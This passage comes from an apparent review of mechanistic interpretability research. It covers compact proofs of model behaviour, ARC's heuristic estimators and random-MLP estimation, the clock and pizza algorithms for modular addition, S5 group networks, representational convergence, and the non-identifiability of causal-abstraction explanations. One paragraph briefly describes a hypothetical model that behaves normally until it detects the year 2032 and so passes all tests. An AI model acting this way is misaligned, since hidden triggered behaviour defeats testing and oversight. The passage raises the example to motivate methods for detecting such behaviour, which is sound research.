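| Sub-cubic, with a correction for shared variables | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they bound parts of the model separately. Suppose y is either 0 or 10, and one part of a model contributes y while another contributes −y. The total is always 0. If we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 for the first and −10 for the second, for a total of −10, which never occurs. The correction in the table moves the second part's dependence on y into the first part before bounding either. In this example it gives the exact answer, and in the experiment it doubled the guarantee.

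### What a short proof says about an explanation

Brute force gives the tightest guarantee but requires no understanding, so a tight guarantee alone doesn't show that an explanation is good. Gross and colleagues therefore look for proofs that are both short and tight. They counted how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained, and found about a billion for brute force and between 4,000 and 16,000 for the shorter proofs. Proofs that leave fewer numbers unexplained tend to be shorter.

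They also compared the guarantee with the quality of the explanation for proofs of the same length. Some strategies treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern, in which bigger numbers get more attention. This pattern was about 600 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between models. The guarantee was tighter for models whose scores were closer to a single pattern. In the clearest case, the ratio explained 41% of the variation in tightness. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if the bound measures how faithful the explanation is.

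The main argument for this test is that an incorrect explanation can't pass by chance. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by replacing the rest of the network with average activations, and a different replacement might have given a different result. A proof, by contrast, has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Anything important that the explanation misses therefore weakens the guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method takes into account many of the qualities of a good scientific explanation.

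The method has been tried only on very simple models. Gross and colleagues studied models without MLPs, could not find a much shorter way to handle the copying step, and report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. Others have since proved similar bounds for small networks that learned group operations. The guarantee also requires a formal statement of what the model should do, which is easy to write for outputting the largest number, but nobody has one for answering an open question honestly.

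### Errors without structure

A larger obstacle appeared even in these tiny models. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and Gross and colleagues could approximate that product by a single pattern with little error. To save more computation, they tried to approximate each matrix separately and then bound the combined error. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

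The proof assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, but in the model they mostly cancel. A thousand independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.3, but they add up to 10 if they all have the same sign. Depth makes the problem worse because the worst case compounds across layers. If each layer can at most triple an error, a proof has to allow for a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 after ten layers, even if errors in the real network never grow.

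Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless. If the errors cancelled for an identifiable reason, a proof could use it. But they suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists, and the errors fail to line up simply because nothing makes them. That is a good reason to expect a small total, but it isn't a proof. If they are right, better interpretability research won't remove the obstacle, because there may be nothing more to understand. They suggest looking for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

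### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, mainly studies such arguments. It has described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. ARC's *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes in arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess of its value. Without an argument that two things are related, the estimator treats them as independent.

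One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, produces an output of all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, too many to try. If we treat each output as an independent random string, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This estimate is reasonable but isn't a proof, and someone who found a hidden regularity in SHA-256 would have to revise it.

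A researcher who takes the same attitude to a network can treat unexplained errors as random noise with a typical total of 0.3, instead of assuming the worst case of 10. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces a draft by Gabriel Wu that gives a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model.

If an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, some other test is needed to rule out bad arguments. According to *ARC progress update*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled in 2025 on the concrete goal of doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, states the underlying conjecture, called the matching sampling principle. For any architecture and any degree of precision, there should be a "mechanistic" estimator that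 does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of the architecture. An explanation would then pass if it predicted the network's behaviour at least as accurately as running the network would with the same amount of computation.

The account states that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. The account's example is a question about the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If each number scores +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, what is the average score?

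Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, which sum to 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that different numbers are unrelated. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results give no information about the other numbers, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better in this case. If the assumption of independence were badly wrong, the estimate could be too, and ARC hopes that some further argument would then explain why and correct it.

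This caution makes sense if a model might behave differently when it matters. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would pass any number of tests before then. An estimator that never extrapolates from tests has to find the behaviour in the weights or allow for it in its estimate.

### Beating sampling on random networks

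ARC's latest substantial result appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The usual method is to draw many inputs, run the network on each, and average the outputs. They instead calculate the answer from the weights, without running the network on any input.

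A single neuron is enough to show the idea. Suppose its two inputs are independent standard Gaussians with weights 3 and 4, and it outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The sum has variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The neuron's average output is this standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating the average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 85,000 samples.

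After the first layer, the activations are no longer Gaussian or independent, so the method has to carry forward additional information in the form of cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. At each layer, the algorithm computes how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants and then approximates the effect of the activation function. It returns the average at the last layer.

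Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate. In a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nʳ when the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order r. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. At large widths it is therefore faster by a factor that grows with n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

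With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the methods are often slower than sampling because the team has not optimised the code.

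The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold. Running 5,695 samples gives almost no information about the probability of an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With about as much computation, their method had a relative error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, around two in a million. A theory of average behaviour would miss failures this rare, though the event here is only a large input to a neuron in a random network.

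They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. If the method improved, it could in principle train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the training data, because gradient descent could reduce the disaster's estimated probability without needing examples of it.

### From random networks to trained ones

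A random network has learned nothing, so it contains no mechanism to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator that works at the start would only need a way to stay accurate after each training step. This inductive step is difficult because training can make particular high-order departures from a Gaussian very important, and the present algorithm would leave them out. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track and to update that advice during training.

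An argument from cryptography supports studying a network's training as well as its finished weights. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network could help, but someone who had watched its structure form might still understand it. This concern also applies to causal abstraction and compact proofs, because both start from a finished network. However, nothing suggests that ordinary training scrambles weights so completely.

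ARC does not yet have a convincing form of this advice. According to the same account, the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Estimators also need to handle real text, which doesn't follow a known formula. ARC has opened part of the problem to the public through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

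In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, so if gradient descent can produce a trained network, a similar search could produce the explanation of how it works. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

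## Are trained networks regular enough for general laws?

Trained networks may be less suited to mathematical description than nature is, and Becker-Kahn could not judge how serious a problem this was. Leventov replied that it is not a problem, because networks are physical systems and therefore wholly natural. Becker-Kahn answered that by "natural" he meant only that nobody had built the system, and Leventov asked why being built should affect whether mathematics can describe it.

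We can infer very little about whether a system follows general laws from its origin. Bridges are man-made but obey the laws of mechanics, while a telephone directory is a physical object whose numbers can't be derived from any law shorter than the directory itself. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that networks, though artificial, behave in interesting ways that nobody can yet predict, and that new sciences often begin this way. Leventov argued that any pattern people can notice must already make mathematical sense. Even if he is right, we still don't know whether one short description covers many networks or each network needs its own.

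Researchers can test for regularities across trained networks by training many of them on the same task from different random starts and comparing the results. Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. But a repeated pattern may still be a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast a law, that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, with a coincidence, that all members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald. A pattern in networks looks more like a law if it still appears when the architecture changes and if someone can derive it from the task.

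Modular addition is a good test case because theorists and experimenters have both studied it for years, and the networks are small enough to train by the hundred.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number n, the modulus. With n = 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned such sums, in order to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. They found waves in the weights and activations, with three to eight frequencies per network, according to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

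The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. With modulus 7, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7),

where the frequency k is the number of steps around the circle between one number and the next. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only at c = 2:

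| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but 1 and 3 score nearly as high. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

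The hard part is adding the angles. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, so it has to multiply numbers computed from a by numbers computed from b. Transformers have no simple operation for this multiplication.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a way to avoid the multiplication. The paper called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and the new method the pizza, because the new one uses the inside of the circle rather than the rim. The network averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. For 5 and 4 that direction is 231.4 degrees, and doubling it gives 462.9, the same total as before. The doubling only requires something like an absolute value, which a network can build from two ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

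The two methods produce different scores. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) writes the pizza algorithm's scores as those of the clock multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. But 6 and 3 lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre and the factor for k = 1 is only 0.22, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4. A second frequency can make up for this, since the factor for 6 and 3 at k = 2 is 0.90.

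Zhong and colleagues found the "pizza" algorithm for modular addition in transformers whose attention weights were fixed and equal, and the "clock" algorithm in some transformers with ordinary attention. They also found both algorithms in a single network. If these findings are right, networks with the same training data can learn different algorithms even for a task this simple, which makes general laws less likely.

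### Deriving the waves

Theorists meanwhile asked why waves appear. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Squaring a sum produces the product xy that the clock uses, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for weights of a given overall size, this solution has the largest margin, meaning the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. Each neuron handles a single frequency, but together they cover every frequency. In the table the gap grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 3.5 with all three.

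This is the kind of theorem Becker-Kahn hoped for. It derives what a network should learn from the task and a preference for large margins. But it doesn't quite fit the transformers, which used three to eight frequencies when dozens were available. McCracken and colleagues found that networks learn all the frequencies, as the theorem predicts, if they have one hidden layer and receive the numbers directly, but only a few if they have a second hidden layer or learn their own embedding of the numbers. The researchers don't know why either change reduces the number of frequencies.

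They do have a theorem about how many frequencies are enough. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ·m, provided that

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the top score, this gives 5 frequencies for a modulus of n = 59 and 11 for n = 50,000. The number of frequencies should therefore grow like the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this in networks trained with moduli of very different sizes.

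*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the circle in a different way, from the symmetries of the task. According to the paper, if the embeddings lie on a closed line and the network has learned that a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), the line must be equivalent to a circle, possibly wound through many dimensions. The derivation doesn't depend on the details of the architecture, but it assumes that the network has learned these symmetries.

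Neural collapse, a law with wider scope, did worse. It says that classifiers often spread their classes out until all are equally far apart, which would take 58 dimensions for 59 possible answers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which the networks instead arranged the answers on a circle in two dimensions. The circle preserves relations between the answers that are lost when all are equally far apart, so a good law for trained networks may have to take the task into account.

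### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem about one modulus into problems about its factors. Suppose we want a number below 15 that has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The numbers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 meet the first condition, 4, 9 and 14 meet the second, and only 14 meets both.

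Each of these sets is a coset, a class of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed number. A prime modulus such as 7 has no useful cosets, but the waves give sets that can be used in a similar way. In the table, k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and the whole procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

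They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, over a wide range of training settings. Nearly all first-layer neurons were close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and replacing neurons with fitted waves mostly left accuracy unchanged. Fitting neurons in later transformer layers also required waves in a + b. With modulus 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn the frequencies that give exact cosets.

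This is good evidence for a common strategy, but it doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. The Clock and Pizza algorithms can both use approximate cosets to narrow down the answer and still combine the inputs a and b differently. A less detailed description fits more networks, so we have to specify the level of detail when we claim that a strategy is universal.

Many of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), they argue that the clock does not arise in practice and that the supposed clock networks are really pizzas. Write θ_a and θ_b for the angles of the two numbers. If a neuron shifts both waves by the same angle φ, its input is

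cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b)·cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)·sin φ.

The two brackets are the coordinates of the pizza's sum, so all neurons of that frequency together encode only the sum's position in a disc. If the two shifts are unrelated, the neurons encode all four cosines and sines, which form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under the theorem's assumptions, the clock's representation cannot occur.

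If the shifts match, a network's neurons respond most strongly when a = b, so one can classify a network by checking whether they do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did this for hundreds of networks with modulus 59. The shifts nearly always matched in transformers with either kind of attention, and the two distributions were very similar but not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined a group of neurons in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in that group, and the points formed a disc.

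Only one architecture, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of mixing them first, learned the torus. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks may learn either a universal shape or a projection of it. This is a weaker form of universality than identical circuits, but the theorem shows which shape to expect from the distribution of the shifts.

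The first layer is only part of the computation. Zhong and colleagues had run every input and confirmed that the angle doubles, but they had not explained how the neurons double it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. If many neurons with evenly spaced shifts φ each compute ReLU(cos(x − φ)), and the network adds their outputs with weights cos 2φ, the total is close to a multiple of cos 2x. This mechanism is more specific than either the clock or the pizza, and researchers took well over a year to find it in one of the most closely studied networks in the field.

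### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Order matters in S₅ but not in modular addition, so researchers can use S₅ to test whether an account of modular addition applies more widely.

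Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) thought the clock algorithm for modular addition generalizes to networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. In their account, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure is the clock algorithm. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For ordinary permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that stay in place. If we combine the two rearrangements and then undo a candidate, all five objects are back in place when the candidate is right, and at most three are when it is wrong.

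Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task but explained the network in terms of cosets. For example, the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4 form a coset. One neuron might be inactive when the combined rearrangement is in that coset, and otherwise raise the scores of all rearrangements outside it. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of object and place, and together they determine the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this conflict to argue for agreed standards.

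Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on S₅ and found that every network had the properties each team reported, so both teams had described individual neurons correctly. But neither account explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and the coset account is compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

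Wu and colleagues propose that the network learns a small set of vectors that the group's matrices permute. In the most common case for S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of them, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. An ideal circuit treats all inputs alike, so checking one of the 14,400 inputs checks them all. Verifying the real network then only requires a bound on how far it is from the ideal one.

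That gives a compact proof, and Wu and colleagues used such proofs to compare the accounts. Proofs based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Proofs based on their own account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force takes, but the bound was close to zero for roughly half. On inspection, they found 45 networks in which some pairs of vectors were missing or the neurons did not fit together as their account requires. The bound averaged 91.7% for the other 55.

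The 0% is weaker evidence against the coset account than it appears, because it depends on how the informal explanation was translated into a proof, and Wu and colleagues concede that their translation may have been too pessimistic. A low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found the right proof, although a high one strongly supports an explanation. McCracken and colleagues read the coset result as a refutation of Chughtai and colleagues, whereas Wu and colleagues treat both accounts as incomplete. Wu and colleagues' reading fits the evidence better, because their own account describes neurons that have both of the reported properties.

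The new account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the first representation and 10 for the second, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation. This law describes what training tends to produce, and it holds even though the individual networks differ.

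### Do large models converge?

Nobody can list the symmetries of ordinary language, so researchers who study large models compare representations instead. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They gave images to vision models and matching captions to language models, and found that better models had more similar representations.

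In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in how researchers measure the similarity between two models' representations. Some scores rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

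To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the best match many times, and used a high value from these results as the new zero. If the real score is 0.5 and the new zero is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

The effect of the correction depended on the measure. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Neighbour overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that both models agree on, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

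*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while kernel alignment is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree of links and counts the links that both trees share. This measure also rose with capability, and across 204 pairs of models it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. When the distances also had to match, the trend flattened at both the local and global scales.

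The high correlation may arise because such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the links the two trees share are nearest-neighbour links, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one.

They also question the original correction. The threshold from shuffling rises with certain properties of the larger models, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the subtraction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend with language-model size kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

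Another team had reported that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger test sets. Shi and colleagues trace at least part of this to fixing the number of neighbours at ten. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 items but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so the test becomes much finer as the set grows. With suitable features, the overlap stayed nearly constant if the number of neighbours grew with the test set.

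The finding that different models place the same inputs near each other has therefore held up best, at least at a fairly coarse scale. But the language models in Gröger and colleagues' study come from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are now old. Simon and colleagues observe that networks have come to behave alike more often as engineers have settled on the same best practices, so some of the convergence may reflect shared engineering habits. Two models can also place a photograph of a dog near one of a wolf using different circuits.

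### From toy tasks to language models

The induction head is the clearest case of a mechanism found in both small models and large language models. Elhage and colleagues explained it in a two-layer model. It performs a simple operation that is useful in almost any text, much as representing numbers as points on a circle is useful for any modular sum.

The evidence for Fourier methods in language models is weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This suggests that the model sorts numbers by remainder in at least one case, because the numbers ending in 6 are exactly those with remainder 6 when divided by 10, which form a coset. The feature doesn't show that the model places numbers on a circle or combines waves of several frequencies.

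The derivations are harder to transfer than the mechanisms because, like compact proofs, they need an exact statement of the task, and nobody has one for open conversation. The tendency toward circuits that need fewer neurons might transfer more easily, since researchers could look for it without a complete description of the task. However, the S₅ result is evidence for this tendency in only one kind of small network.

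Researchers also cannot repeat the experiments on a company's largest model, because the company usually trains it only once. With S₅, they can train hundreds of networks and find out how often an account holds. The S₅ networks had the same architecture and data and were almost perfectly accurate, but 45 out of 100 departed from the best available account. Someone who had studied only one network that fit the account, and assumed the rest worked the same way, would have been wrong about nearly half of them. A study of a single language model carries the same risk.

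## Do formal tests single out one explanation?

The S₅ networks differed from one another, so no single account could fit them all. Several incompatible accounts can also fit a single network and all pass the same formal test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions rule out every rival. Two teams argued in 2025 that the usual tests in interpretability fall well short of ruling out every rival.

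### A map for every algorithm

The result of a causal abstraction test depends on the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations of the activations, but the general definition allows any recoding that one can undo. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every such recoding is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

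- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds almost surely for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
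- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. Suppose again that a network adds a, b and c, and we want to show that it first computes S = a + b. The inputs can be put in a list, and there are far more real numbers than places in a list, so the map can give every activation that occurs in a layer its own number. Each coordinate of the recoded activations holds such a number and therefore identifies the whole input. We pick one coordinate as the site for S and can always look up the right value of S there, even if the network never computed it.

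With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 10) as the source, we swap the chosen coordinate. It now identifies the source, while the others still identify the base. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it becomes when we undo the recoding. The algorithm that computes a + b first predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations from which the network outputs 12. To show instead that the network computes b + c first, we choose activations from which it outputs 15 + 1 = 16. There are always enough unused activations to give each mixture its own, because small changes to the activations don't change the output. Repeating the construction layer by layer gives a perfect match for either algorithm.

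This construction does not depend on how the network adds, because the map contains the algorithm's predictions and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps and scored them on swaps left out of training. They first used Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of items. With rotations, the interchange intervention accuracy of the obvious algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer of their small network, which suggests that the two comparisons are located in the earlier layers. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were located. The most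 complex map scored over 80% even when the network's weights were still random.

One algorithm, which stores the first item unchanged and does the rest in a single step, did not fit. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, roughly what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the activations seem to contain the first item.

They also tried indirect object identification on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave it to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave it to"). The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched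 it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

An untrained model does not satisfy the theorem's last assumption, but the proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap. When the base and source differ, the map can steer the model to the predicted output even if the model would have answered both sentences wrongly, which probably explains these scores.

The maps did fail in one experiment, where accuracy was low on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names. The ordinary test, which used new sentences but familiar names, had not revealed this. Researchers therefore need test inputs that differ from the training inputs in a way that matters for the explanation.

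Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Any algorithm can be made to fit if every map is allowed, but allowing only simple maps may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property on its own, so its success doesn't show that the network uses that property. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise or control for a probe's complexity but never agreed on one.

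### Every explanation of a small network

Complicated maps are only part of the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, compared two strategies on networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test each one. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction.

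Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value one can read from the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the second strategy, they tested only two algorithms, and both had places in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

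Some of these explanations differ very little. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In two of them, the neurons p and q in the second hidden layer have these values:

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is "not p" under one interpretation and "q and not p" under the other. Both give the correct output in every row, and they disagree only when p and q are both 0, which never happens in an ordinary run. A researcher could make it happen by taking p from a run on inputs 0 and 1, and q from a run on inputs 1 and 1. The output would then be 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second. The count of 45,543 therefore overstates how much ambiguity would remain after more interventions. Some of the 85 circuits probably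 also omit parts that the full network uses and would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since they already passed intervention tests. But the test was easy, because two binary inputs give four combinations and so only 16 pairs of base and source for each variable. Even so, it excluded most candidates in the second network, where only four of 56 formulas for XOR had a valid mapping.

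Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks, skipping the densest circuits to reduce computation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

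Language models are much larger than these networks but also have much more to compute. These two differences have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues give one larger example, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain at least one.

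Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Allowing only linear maps

Researchers usually respond to the theorem by keeping the maps linear, as distributed alignment search does. The proof then fails, because a rotation can't store a separate answer for every mixture of two inputs. A high score is also harder to get and gives more information about the network.

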